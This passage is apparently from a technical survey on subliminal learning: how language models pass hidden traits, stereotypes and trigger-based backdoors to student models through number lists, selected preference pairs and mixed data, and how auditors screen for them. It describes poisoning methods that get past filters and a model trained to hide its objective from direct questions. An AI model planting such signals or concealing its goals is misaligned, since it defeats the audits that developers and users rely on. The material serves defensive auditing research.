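w = log Pr(r | p, s) − log Pr(r | p) ≈ ⟨v, ψ(p, r)⟩.

A score of 0.05 means that the instruction makes the answer about 5% more likely. An answer that says "I love owls" would score far higher, but a list of numbers can also have a small positive score. Lists from the owl-loving teacher must have a positive score on average, because the average of w over a prompted model's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and it is never negative.

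Fine-tuning raises the sum of the log-probabilities of the training answers. Because the inner product is linear, this sum is approximately the inner product of the model's default position, φ(∅), with the sum of the example vectors. Each example therefore shifts the default position slightly, and the shifts add up. If their sum has a positive component along v, the model behaves somewhat as though it had received the instruction. This step assumes that fine-tuning moves φ but leaves ψ nearly unchanged, which Syla and Li call a working hypothesis.

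### A worked example

Suppose that each of 10,000 examples has an average tilt of 0.05 towards a trait, with random variation of 0.5 around that average. For one example, the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1. If the examples are independent, their tilts add up in full, but much of their noise cancels:

total tilt = 10,000 × 0.05 = 500,

total noise = √10,000 × 0.5 = 50.

The ratio for the whole set is 10. Assuming the noise follows a bell curve, a reader who could see every score would find that about 54% of the examples lean towards the trait, compared with 50% in a dataset without a tilt. No single example would look suspicious, and deleting a thousand at random would only lower the ratio to 9.5.

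Much depends on the word "independent". If the noise in any two examples has a correlation of just 0.01, the total noise becomes

0.5 × √(10,000 × (1 + 9,999 × 0.01)) ≈ 502,

and the ratio drops to about 1. Examples that share a topic, a template or an author may well be correlated to this extent, so 10,000 near-copies can carry much less of a signal than 10,000 varied examples.

Experiments support the idea that noise is the main obstacle. Chen, Ding and colleagues gave some students only the numbers that the teacher happened to write, and others the teacher's full probabilities for every possible next token. A few hundred lists were enough to recover the teacher's hidden vector almost exactly from the full probabilities, but recovery from the written numbers alone was still much less accurate after tens of thousands of lists. Since a few hundred lists already contain the necessary information,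 the additional lists mainly average out the noise.

This means an auditor can't set one threshold for every kind of training and ignore any smaller number of examples. A ratio of 10 measures how clearly the tilt stands out from chance. It doesn't predict how far the model will move, because that depends on how the model is trained.

### Slanted selection from ordinary data

The log-linear account implies that a hidden signal doesn't need a teacher. Any large collection of ordinary examples will include some that lean very slightly towards a given trait, and a subset chosen for that lean should teach it. Aden-Ali and colleagues tested this on preference data, where each prompt has a preferred answer r⁺ and a rejected answer r⁻. The score of a pair is the difference between the scores of its answers:

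w(pair) = w(r⁺) − w(r⁻).

They took existing collections meant for training helpful assistants, removed the pairs directly related to the target behaviour, and kept the pairs that a model scored highest. Students trained on these subsets, without any system prompt, showed the behaviour. One subset contained no Spanish, yet the student trained on it answered in Spanish. Other subsets made students favour an animal or adopt the persona of an evil ruler. The method also worked when the student and the scoring model came from different model families.

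*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) confirmed that selected pairs strengthen the target trait more than a random subset of the same data. Aden-Ali and colleagues expect selection to work less well on ordinary question-and-answer data, where the examples tend to be less varied and already push towards some other behaviour.

This is perhaps the hardest case for someone judging a dataset, because every pair would pass a check against the original collection. Such a slant could also arise by accident, for instance if a developer uses a slanted model to filter examples for quality.

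A model that only labels data may have a similar influence. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), a judge model with a preference for one animal chose the better of two answers. Training student models on its choices strengthened their preference for that animal, and training them on the reversed choices weakened it. The effect was not consistent across animals, so this is weaker evidence than the work on selected pairs.

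It is not obvious why selected pairs work across model families when number lists do not. Aden-Ali and colleagues assume that different models represent prompts and answers in roughly the same way, but if this held for all text, number lists should work across families too. Selected pairs may work because ordinary sentences retain a trace of meaning that any model can pick up.

In phantom transfer, a teacher model with a preference answers ordinary instructions, a filter removes every answer that refers to the preference, and student models from other families still acquire the preference. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) treats the bias as a property of the text alone and looks for it in the vocabulary. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, report that people and judge models can often identify the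 preference by reading this data closely. A closer reading may therefore be worthwhile when a dataset shifts a model unrelated to the one that wrote it. If the dataset shifts only related models, reading will probably reveal nothing, and the auditor has to find out which model wrote the data.

### Social stereotypes in stories and code

Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, tried to pass on social stereotypes rather than harmless traits such as a favourite animal. They used text of the kind that companies train on. They first weakened a teacher model's safety training and gave the model a system prompt that stated a stereotype as fact. The teacher then wrote stories, computer code and solutions to mathematics problems. A keyword filter removed every text that named the target group, and a judge model removed those that referred to it indirectly.

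The students were three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each trained on data from a teacher of its own kind. Cho and colleagues tested them with questions from the BBQ benchmark that cannot be answered from the information given, so that "unknown" is always correct. The score is

bias score = (tendency to choose the stereotyped answer) × (1 − accuracy) × 100.

The table shows how many points the score rose relative to the original model.

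| Target group and training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims, stories | 46.3 | 35.4 | 26.8 |
| Poor people, stories | 21.9 | 7.6 | 7.7 |
| Black people, stories | 16.6 | 14.5 | 8.9 |
| Men as leaders, stories | 16.0 | 20.6 | 22.3 |
| Average, stories | 25.2 | 19.5 | 16.4 |
| Average, code | 15.8 | 2.5 | 5.5 |

Each figure is the largest rise measured after any pass through the training data, so the effects look larger than they would at a point fixed in advance. For Llama, the average for stories was 21.6 after three passes and 22.0 after six, so the exaggeration is modest. The average for code fell from 13.2 to 4.5 over the same passes, so the peak of 15.8 is a poor guide to what a developer would end up with.

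The score also mixes changes in caution with changes in stereotyping. Suppose a model answers "unknown" 90% of the time and has a stereotyping tendency of 0.5 in the remaining answers. Its score is 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 = 5. If training only makes the model less cautious, so that it answers "unknown" half the time, the score rises to 25 even though the tendency hasn't changed. The same false reading can arise when a model stops declining political questions.

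A loss of caution can't explain the whole effect, though. After Llama trained on the stories about Muslims' supposed dangerousness, which had every mention of Muslims removed, its score rose by 31.7 points for Muslims and fell by an average of 3.0 for other religious groups. The effect was less targeted for gender, where Llama's score rose by 16.0 points for men and by 8.4 for other groups.

Control datasets help to locate the cause. The full procedure raised Llama's average by 21.6 points. Stories from a teacher with weakened safety training but no stereotype in its prompt raised it by 4.7, and stories from an ordinary teacher, also with no stereotype in its prompt, raised it by 0.9. Training on data from a teacher with intact safety training generally reduced the bias, which is some reassurance about data from well-behaved commercial models, at least for crude stereotypes.

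The teacher's model family also mattered here. Mistral's average rose by 19.3 points with data from a Mistral teacher and by 6.6 with data from a Llama teacher. OLMo's rose by 13.5 points with data from an OLMo teacher and fell by 2.7 with data from a Llama teacher. Most of the signal therefore seems to be specific to a model family, but the remaining effect on Mistral might come from traces of meaning that the filters missed.

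Student models picked up stereotypes that are common in human writing far more easily than the opposite stereotypes. Cho and colleagues trained Llama students on data from teachers with opposing prompts and had GPT-4o judge the students' free-form answers. The share of answers with the targeted bias rose by 61.6 percentage points when that bias was that poor people are lazy, but by 4.6 when it was that they are diligent. For race, the rises were 49.6 points for "athletic" and 3.6 for "academic". The researchers suggest that fine-tuning mainly amplifies tendencies already established in pre-training. If the same is true of politics, it should be easiest to covertly shift a model towards positions it already partly holds.

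The paper concludes that the students' general abilities barely changed, but its figures leave some doubt. It reports changes of at most 0.12 percentage points on three ability tests. One of these, MBPP, has fewer than a thousand programming problems, so one more failure would normally lower the score by about 0.1 points, yet some of the reported changes are smaller than that. The figures may be fractions rather than percentage points. If so, the largest loss would be 12 percentage points, and an ordinary ability test would reveal that something had changed.

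The experiments make a covert shift in political stances more plausible but do not demonstrate one, because they tested stereotypes. A question about who probably planted a bomb has a correct answer, "unknown", while most questions about taxation or abortion have no correct answer.

### What the student picks up

The log-linear account describes probabilities, but not which tokens carry a signal or what changes inside the student. Several other explanations try to cover these. The first was token entanglement, which Zur and colleagues proposed in 2025. A model computes the probabilities of all its tokens from the same internal state, so raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of some unrelated tokens, perhaps a particular number. The owl-loving teacher then writes that number more often, and a student that learns to write it becomes more likely to say "owl".

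Schrodi and colleagues later removed the entangled tokens from the training data, and the trait still passed on. They traced it instead to divergence tokens, which occur at the few points in a number list where teachers with different favourites would write different next tokens. According to Nief and colleagues, the effect disappears if training ignores those points. This locates the signal in the data but doesn't explain why learning some digits would make a model prefer owls.

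In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for that step. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in some direction. The researchers found that a system prompt such as "You love cats" acts much like a steering vector, which they estimated as the average difference in internal activity with and without the prompt. A teacher with this vector added writes slightly different numbers. A student with the same internals can match those numbers most easily by learning the same vector, which then also affects its answers about animals.

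Removing the vector from a prompted teacher as it wrote meant that its numbers passed on almost none of the preference. Numbers from an unprompted model passed on the preference when the vector was added to that model. In the student, undoing the change along the learned vector removed more than half of the acquired behaviour. The explanation also accounts for why the teacher and student need a shared starting point, since another model represents the same concept along different internal directions.

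Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals and found that the vectors that made a model name an animal when added directly were largely the same ones that passed on through numbers (correlation 0.75). The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did neither. An auditor with access to the suspected teacher could add a trait's vector to it directly to judge whether the trait is likely to spread.

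A single vector doesn't explain everything a student learns, however. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) passed on things that a system prompt cannot easily produce. They trained a teacher to count letters accurately and had it answer unrelated instructions. Training a student on those answers raised its letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%, while the best steering vector they could find raised it to 48.8%. On counts above the range in the teacher's training, the student was right 11.1% of the time, and the steered model was never right.

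Another of their teachers answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its students saw only number lists, but they answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name, and never otherwise. So data without a trigger in it can pass on a backdoor. An auditor who tested such a student only on prompts without women's names would miss the backdoor. These students learned from the teacher's full probabilities for 90,000 lists. A student trained on the written numbers alone needed 4.5 million lists and reached at most 17%.

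These explanations are more complementary than participants in the debate sometimes suggest. Divergence tokens carry the signal in the data, and in simple cases a steering vector closely approximates what the student learns. The steering vector is much like the direction v in the log-linear account, but it describes the model's internal activity, while v describes probabilities. Token entanglement is the weakest of the four as a general explanation, because removing the entangled tokens does not remove the effect.

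Another finding fits none of them neatly. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) added random noise to the weights of both teacher and student, and the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times in Llama. They conclude that structure in the weights that has no meaning of its own is crucial to the transfer.

### Cautious training can strengthen the effect

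Regularisation limits how much training can change a model. One form is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the most common way to train an adapter. Its rank sets how many independent directions the change to each block of weights can use, so a lower rank is a tighter limit. A developer might reasonably expect tight limits to protect against unwanted side effects.

Feng and colleagues found the opposite in November 2026. They trained Qwen students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that preferred cats. A student trained by updating all its weights named cats 3% of the time, no more often than an untrained model, while a student trained with a rank-1 adapter named them 87% of the time. Penalizing large weight changes had a similar effect, and led high-rank adapters to acquire a preference they had barely picked up without the penalty. They saw broadly the same pattern in phantom transfer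 and in selected preference pairs.

More data also strengthened the effect, provided it was new. With 500,000 different lists, every student acquired the preference strongly, including those without any limits. Repeating 10,000 lists 40 times was much less effective, and left the high-rank students with a weaker preference than two passes through 25,800 different lists did. This is expected from the worked example, because repeating an example also repeats its noise.

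Feng and colleagues hypothesise that regularisation favours simple solutions. A student can fit a set of number lists by memorising them or by making one general change that makes all of them slightly more likely. On their account, memorising becomes harder when the student has less freedom or more lists to learn, which favours the general change, and that change also gives the student the love of cats. They expect complex traits to need more freedom.

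The result overturns an earlier conclusion by Nief and colleagues, who found that the effect was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when all the weights could change, and called it an artefact of LoRA. They had used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for every rank. When Feng and colleagues adjusted it for each rank, the effect was strongest at the lowest ranks and declined as rank increased. The pattern is less settled for selected preference pairs, where an earlier post, *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, reported that the effect grew with rank.

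A trial run is therefore informative only if it resembles the real one. An auditor who tests a sample of 10,000 examples with unrestricted fine-tuning may find nothing, and the customer may then train a small adapter on the full dataset and get a strong shift. Companies often choose small adapters, the riskier setting, because they are cheap.

### When the effect fails

Transfer fails most reliably when the student model is unrelated to the teacher. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Nemotron model on the answers of their letter-counting Qwen teacher, and it scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control. Direct training raised the Nemotron model's score to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the task.

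A change of context can also hide the effect. Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, using Qwen's default system prompt. The student named wolves in up to 50% of answers when tested with the same prompt, but in about 13% with no system prompt, slightly above the original 9%. Most of the effect depended on what the adapter did at the word "Qwen" in the prompt. The preference was still in the weights without the prompt, so an auditor should test a model with both the system prompt used in training and the one that users will have.

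The content of the data also limits what a teacher model can pass on. Cho and colleagues found no meaningful rise in stereotyping after training on mathematics (the largest was 2.5 points). A correct solution leaves the teacher few choices that could reflect a trait. Similarly, *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* found that random numbers and gibberish passed on a preference better than medical text did. But Cloud and colleagues found that a misaligned teacher did pass on its trait through mathematical reasoning, so mathematics isn't safe in general.

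Some models seem resistant under one method but not another. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) tried prompted teachers with four models, and only Qwen passed on the preferences to a meaningful extent. When they replaced the prompt with a trained steering vector, all four did. Nief and colleagues saw no effect in Llama 3.1, but Cho and colleagues found their largest rises in stereotyping in that model.

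### Tests on political and moral stances

There is little direct evidence that neutral-looking data can shift a model's political or moral stances. The closest thing to a moral trait that researchers have passed on through such data is misalignment, which shows up as a general readiness to give harmful answers. A model could become more willing to give harmful answers without changing its position on euthanasia or the death penalty.

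Several experiments have used political or religious targets. Feng and colleagues studied phantom transfer with the United Kingdom, Catholicism and Ronald Reagan, and *Subliminal Learning Across Models* included Stalin. These tests count how often a student model names the target when asked for a favourite, such as a favourite country. A model that names Reagan as its favourite president may also have moved to the right on taxation, as the models trained on country music did on other subjects, but such a count cannot detect that shift.

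Morgulis and Hewitt came closer to testing whether opinions transfer by using whole sentences as targets, including "AI is superior to humans". The transfer failed when the teacher was prompted, but steering the teacher raised the probability the students gave the sentences, though it stayed low. Some of the other targets were false statements, such as that Barack Obama runs Apple, so the experiment measured how likely the students were to produce certain words more than whether they held an opinion.

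*Subliminal Preference Transfer in LLMs*, a small experiment with raters from four countries, is the only direct test on survey opinions, and it found no reliable transfer. The models trained on American and British choices matched their own country's opinions better by only about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is within the margin of error. The models trained on Chilean and Mexican choices matched their own country's opinions slightly worse.

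There is also reason to doubt that stances pass on as readily as favourites. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* compared teachers that loved a thing with teachers that hated it. Students of both kinds of teacher came to represent unrelated images as closer to that thing, by similar amounts. In text, students of teachers that hated owls or crimson rarely named them as favourites (0% and 3% of answers), but still gave those words a higher probability than the original model did. The subject seems to pass on more reliably than the attitude towards it. A student of a teacher with strong views on immigration might bring up immigration more often without moving towards the teacher's side, and counting those mentions would not show whether its views had shifted.

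## Screening the data before training

An auditor can test a dataset for slant before anyone trains a model on it. The easiest tests involve checking records and reading the examples, and they work best when the examples express the slant openly. When the slant lies in small differences of probability, as with number lists, the auditor has to score every example with a model and then judge the dataset as a whole.

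### Origin records

An auditor first needs to know who supplied the data, which model wrote or labelled it, what instructions that model had, and what was removed afterwards. These records don't reveal a slant directly, but they help the auditor choose later tests. Number lists pass on a trait almost only to models related to the one that wrote them, so a list from an unrelated model is less of a concern. The safety training of the model that wrote the data also matters, since Cho and colleagues saw little or no rise in stereotyping when that training was intact.

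If somebody selected the examples from a larger collection, the auditor should ask for the whole collection. The auditor should then compare the selection with random subsets of the same size, because selected preference pairs look ordinary one by one.

A dataset's records can be incomplete or forged. Even accurate records can fail to reveal a slant, because a supplier may document a slanted dataset honestly without knowing that its model is slanted.

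### Filters and judge models

A keyword filter finds names and phrases from a list, and a moderation filter flags abuse, threats and similar content. Both cost almost nothing to run and catch open opinion, the most visible of the five grades of data, but neither helps much with the less visible grades. The economics answers passed moderation, and the biased stories and code from Cho and colleagues passed even guard models, which are trained specifically to recognise harmful text.

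A judge model costs more, but it can pick up what a text implies and read many examples together. The auditor can give it a large sample and ask what kind of person would have written all of it. This should work reasonably well for the economics and country music data. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda write in *GhostBusters* that judge models can work well when a behaviour is obvious from the documents, but that the task becomes much harder when the signal is subtle and spread across the dataset.

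*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that filters failed to remove a planted preference even when the defender knew the scheme. In a forum comment, co-author tolga h dur described an informal test of whether a judge could at least name the preference. Claude had identified the preferences in three datasets in someone else's experiment, where the prompt explained subliminal learning. In the informal test, Claude was given the same datasets without that explanation and told only that the data was meant to make a model concise and might be poisoned. It got one of the three right. It recognised the dataset favouring Stalin as pro-Russian, but thought the one favouring New York City promoted hallucinations and the one favouring the United Kingdom suppressed ability on design tasks.

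Three cases are too few to establish a detection rate, but the wrong answers show that a judge primed to find poisoned data can confidently explain poisoning that isn't there. An auditor should include some datasets known to be clean, without telling the judge which they are, and count how often it flags them as poisoned.

### Scoring a dataset for a suspected trait

Averaging the log-linear score over a whole dataset can reveal a tilt towards a trait that no single example shows. Cho and colleagues tested this average as a screen for the stereotypes they had planted.

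1. The auditor states the suspected trait in one sentence.
2. A model computes the average log-linear score of the dataset for that sentence.
3. The model does the same for 20 control sentences with the same grammar but a harmless subject, for example that volcanoes are inherently powerful and unpredictable. The controls are necessary because almost any added sentence changes the probabilities a little.
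4. The auditor calculates

z = (average score for the suspected trait − mean of the 20 control averages) / (standard deviation of the control averages)

and flags the dataset if z is above 3.

The screen flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of 12 neutral ones. It caught 9 of the 12 biased sets of stories and 6 of the 12 biased sets of code. The table shows how much the results depended on the stereotype.

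| Stereotype in the teacher's prompt | Biased datasets flagged | z for Llama's stories | z for Mistral's stories | z for OLMo's stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims as dangerous | 6 of 6 | 10.8 | 7.7 | 7.5 |
| Black people as athletic | 5 of 6 | 6.0 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Poor people as lazy | 3 of 6 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| Men as leaders | 1 of 6 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 1.2 |

Cho and colleagues conclude that the screen detects a stereotype more easily when it passes to the student more strongly. That fits the religious stereotype but not the one about men, so a dataset can pass the screen and still have a large effect. The stories OLMo wrote with the prompt about male leaders raised the student's bias score by 22.3 points but had a z of only 1.2. Its stories with the racial stereotype raised the score by 8.9 points and had a z of 6.2.

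Zero false alarms in 12 neutral datasets is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 22%. The z values for these datasets should also have been scattered around zero, but 11 of the 12 were positive, and their average was 1.2. This is probably because the control sentences describe nature, while the suspected sentences and most stories are about people. Harmless control sentences about people would make a fairer comparison.

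The neutral stories also came from ordinary models, while the biased data came from teachers with weakened safety training. It is unclear how much of a high z reflects the stereotype and how much reflects a general tendency to write unpleasant things, because there was no test on text from a weakened teacher without a stereotype in its prompt. The most hostile of the four stereotypes had the highest scores, but either explanation would predict that.

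The hardest requirement to meet in practice is probably that each model score text it wrote itself. When a model from another family scored neutral data, z reached 6.15. An auditor who doesn't know which model wrote the data could easily mistake an unfamiliar style for a planted bias.

### Searching through many traits

The screen works only if the auditor has a trait to test for, and with covert data they may not suspect any. They could list thousands of candidate traits and test them all, but some tests would raise false alarms by chance. If the z values of clean data follow a standard normal distribution, about one test in 740 exceeds 3, so 10,000 tests would produce 13 or 14 false alarms on average.

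Dividing the 5% error rate by the number of tests, as in an audit of many topics, gives

0.05 / 10,000 = 0.000005.

On a bell curve, a value this rare lies about 4.4 standard deviations above the mean, so the threshold rises from 3 to 4.4. Twelve of the 15 datasets that Cho and colleagues flagged would still exceed it.

A threshold of 4.4 is right only if the auditor knows the spread of the control scores precisely. Twenty controls give only a rough estimate of it, and allowing for that uncertainty raises the threshold to about 6.1, which only seven of the datasets exceed. Extra control sentences are therefore worth adding when the list of traits is long.

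A higher threshold also misses more slanted datasets. Suppose such a dataset has an average z of 4, with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 3 catches it 84% of the time, and a threshold of 4.4 only 34%. Because the signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of the number of examples, the auditor would need about 1.8 times as much data to get back to 84% at the higher threshold. A short list of traits that matter for the intended use is usually better than a list of every conceivable trait.

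### Using a model's internal activity

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed screening training data with persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits. To find one, researchers average the model's activity separately for answers that show the trait and answers that don't, then subtract one average from the other. To screen the data, the auditor measures how far the activity for the training answers extends along the vector, and compares this with the same measurement for the model's own answers to the same prompts.

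Suppose, with invented numbers and only two dimensions, that the persona vector is (0.6, 0.8). If the average activity is (2, 3) for the training answers, its projection onto the vector is

0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6.

If the model's own answers average (2, 2), their projection is 2.8. The difference of 0.8 suggests that training would push the model towards the trait. The comparison matters because some questions bring out a trait no matter who answers them. For example, any answer to a request for an apology will look apologetic.

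In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) built directions in this way for five planted traits, including overconfidence and conflict avoidance. They used the directions to detect the traits and to steer a model towards them. Those traits were visible in the text. Projection may work less well on number lists, because the auditor measures activity in a model reading the numbers, not in the teacher that wrote them.

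Bhalla and colleagues' main contribution is a way to screen preference data without knowing which trait to look for. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity into a large number of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They grouped features that tend to occur together, then looked for concepts more common in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones.

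For a group of similar examples B and a concept R, the measure is

Δ = (mean of u inside B) − (mean of u outside B),

where u is positive for a pair if the features of R appear more in the chosen answer than in the rejected one. Subtracting the mean outside B removes differences that run through the whole dataset, such as a preference for longer answers. The researchers then split the data in half and kept only the results with the same sign in both halves. That is a light check, since pure noise would pass it half the time.

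They applied the screen to Dolci, a public preference dataset, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on it to test the predictions. Across the whole dataset, the predicted changes in concepts explained 90% of the variation in the actual changes. For predictions about particular kinds of prompt, the figure was 58%, partly because some kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data.

The screen also found problems that nobody had planted. Some pairs in Dolci rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and the trained model did become less safe. Others taught it to go along with users' speculative physics or to add more links to answers on sensitive subjects. This is the best evidence so far that a screen can find real data that teaches unintended behavior.

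However, Bhalla and colleagues don't report how often the screen catches datasets known to be slanted, or how often it wrongly flags clean ones. Their 90% refers to changes in the same features they used for the prediction, so it doesn't show that the screen would predict a change in stances. The screen might not work at all on pairs selected for a faint statistical tilt, where the chosen answers need not contain more of any concept a person would recognise.

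### Recovering a hidden instruction

If the data came from a model with a system prompt, recovering that prompt would be the most informative result. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, by Nathan Hu, Sanmi Koyejo and Christopher Potts, introduced a method for this in September 2026, called SALVE (Search-Aided Latent Verbalization).

Unlike fine-tuning, SALVE leaves the weights alone and looks for a system prompt that makes the training answers more likely. For a prompt s, the average loss on a large dataset is

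loss(s) = H + D(s),

where H is a constant and D(s) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers under the teacher's real prompt and the answers under s. Since D(s) is zero for the real prompt and never negative, no other prompt can fit the data better. The difficulty is finding it, since there are far too many possible prompts to try them all. SALVE proceeds in three steps.

1. Learn a soft prompt. A written prompt enters a model as a series of vectors, one for each token. A soft prompt is a series of vectors that need not correspond to any words, so a computer can adjust them gradually until they fit the data.
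2. Have the model put the soft prompt into words. The soft prompt takes the place of the system prompt, and the researchers ask the model to repeat its system prompt.
3. Search for the best wording. The model often falls back on something generic, such as that it is a helpful assistant. SALVE therefore builds the text sentence by sentence. In each round the model proposes 64 continuations, SALVE tests how well each resulting text fits 256 training examples, and the four best go on to the next round. After 12 rounds it returns the text that fitted best.

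The main test used number lists from Qwen teacher models prompted to favour cats, dogs, eagles or owls, with five runs for each animal. SALVE identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. When the researchers gave a model the prompts SALVE recovered, it named that animal as its favourite in 88% of answers, compared with 98% under the original prompts and 5% under Qwen's default prompt.

Seven search methods that don't ask the model to verbalise anything never recovered the animal's name. Several found text that fitted the numbers better than the default prompt did, but it was gibberish. An older method that also verbalises a soft prompt succeeded in 17 of 20 runs, and SALVE without its sentence-by-sentence search succeeded in 18. Success therefore seems to depend on verbalising the soft prompt, and the search adds little in this simple case.

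SALVE also recovered the teachers' preferences from number lists from which the Llama students had learned very little. A recovered instruction is thus evidence of how somebody made the data, and the auditor still has to find out whether training on the data shifts a model. But a trial run that shows no shift is no reason to ignore the instruction, because the same models did acquire the preference when Hu and colleagues trained them differently.

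The method also worked on preference pairs that a small OLMo model had selected to convey sycophancy or misalignment, even when a model from another family recovered the prompts. A separate model read each recovered prompt and guessed what behaviour to expect. For almost every model tested, at least one of three runs produced a prompt that revealed the trait, while prompts recovered from randomly chosen pairs almost never did. An auditor would not know in advance which of the three runs to trust, and recovered prompts can contain invented details, such as a warning about being judgemental about carbohydrates in one prompt from the sycophancy data.

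The theory assumes that the dataset is very large, that one prompt produced all of it, and that nobody filtered the answers or changed how the teacher sampled them. SALVE still worked in experiments that broke some of these assumptions. It does need access to the weights of a model that can describe a soft prompt. Since one short text can't express everything that fine-tuning can teach, SALVE may find only the most prominent trait in a dataset.

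Hu and colleagues tested only data with deliberately planted traits, none of which were political or moral stances. SALVE might well recover a free-market persona from the economics answers, but it could just as easily return a prompt about writing dry, technical prose, because that style is more conspicuous in the data.

### Sources that are harmless only on their own

Companies usually combine data from several sources, but approving each source separately can go wrong because diluting poisoned examples with other data can make them more potent. Clarke and colleagues showed this effect in November 2026 and call it homeopathic learning.

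In their main experiment, a Qwen teacher instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 number lists for a user with a particular name. A student trained on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the student answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt contained the name, and never otherwise. Extra training on the 5,000 lists alone did not have this effect, so it came from the contrast between the two sets of lists, not from the additional training steps.

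The effect occurs with images as well as number lists. A small classifier trained on handwritten digits, some of which had a white patch in one corner and the wrong label "7", misread 9.8% of patched digits of other kinds as sevens. Adding correctly labelled digits without the patch raised that rate to 60.5%, whereas adding the same number of digits that provided no contrast lowered it from 9.8% to 6.2%.

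Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned lists, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name) always occur together, so the data don't determine which of them predicts German. Regularisation favours the smallest change to the student that fits the data. Because the task is a much more prominent feature than the name, that change links German to number lists, and nobody notices the link in ordinary conversation. In the clean lists, the task occurs without German, which leaves the name as the explanation.

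In the model, the share of the teacher's trait that appears in ordinary conversations containing the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀)).

Here nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly regularisation resists linking the trait with the task and with the trigger, and a is much smaller than c. With the values that the researchers use for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give

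L = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30) ≈ 0.03.

With 100,000 closely matching clean lists, the last term shrinks from 30 to 0.015, and L rises to about 0.76. With unrelated clean data, q is 0 and L stays at 0.03. These values resemble the experiment's results, but the constants could be chosen freely, so the match is not independent evidence. The model also doesn't explain why a small Gemma student learned the German habit without any clean data once it had enough poisoned lists.

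When Clarke and colleagues removed the names that acted as the trigger, the German answers disappeared in all nine versions of the experiment they tried. But a trigger can also arise by accident. If one supplier's data is slanted and has its own template or header, while similar data from other suppliers has neither, that template or header could become the trigger. The researchers suggest standardising such features before mixing the sources, though they haven't tested this. They used small models and purpose-built data, so it is unknown how often the effect occurs in practice.

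Homeopathic learning is mainly a problem for tests that look at what a dataset does to a model, such as a trial training run on one source. The log-linear score looks for traces in the text, which are there whether or not the clean data is present. For that score, mixing is actually harmful. Take the figures from the earlier worked example, an average tilt of 0.05 per poisoned example and random variation of 0.5. For 5,000 poisoned examples alone, the signal-to-noise ratio is

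(5,000 × 0.05) / (√5,000 × 0.5) ≈ 7.1.

After 100,000 clean examples without a tilt join them, the signal is the same but the noise is greater:

(5,000 × 0.05) / (√105,000 × 0.5) ≈ 1.5.

An auditor should therefore score each source separately but run any trial training on the complete mixture.

### How often an alarm is right

Even a good test raises mostly false alarms if poisoned data is rare. Suppose that one dataset in 1,000 is poisoned, and that a test catches 90% of poisoned datasets but also flags 5% of clean ones. Among 100,000 datasets, 100 are poisoned and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 clean ones, which is 4,995. The share of alarms that are right is

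90 / (90 + 4,995) ≈ 1.8%.

Lowering the false-alarm rate helps far more than catching the last few poisoned datasets. With perfect detection and the same 5% false-alarm rate, poisoned datasets would still make up less than 2% of those flagged. With 90% detection and a 0.1% false-alarm rate, they would make up 47%. None of the screens described here has been tested on enough clean datasets to show that its false-alarm rate is close to 0.1%.

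A second test can help if its errors are independent of the first test's errors. If a dataset fails two independent tests, each as accurate as the one in the example, the probability that it is poisoned rises to about 24%. The log-linear score and SALVE are probably not independent, because both rely on a model's probabilities for the same answers and an unfamiliar writing style could mislead both.

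The figure of one in 1,000 is only an illustration for deliberate poisoning. Accidental slants may be much more common. The starting estimate also depends on what the auditor knows about the particular dataset. If suspicious origin records lead the auditor to estimate a one in ten chance of poisoning, a single alarm from the same test raises it to 67%.

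## Examining the trained model

An auditor who never saw the training data, or found nothing wrong with it, can still test the model. The auditor's level of access determines what the tests can reveal.

### Asking the model directly

The easiest test is to ask the model what its politics are, or whether its training gave it an agenda. An admission is worth following up, but a denial is weak evidence that the model has no agenda. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged auditors to find it. Lamerton and Roger (2026) report in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that direct questions never revealed that objective under realistic conditions.

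That model had learned to conceal its objective. A model that shifted by accident has had no such training, but it may still describe the shift inaccurately, like the apparent centrists in *Navigating the digital spectrum* whose answers leaned left.

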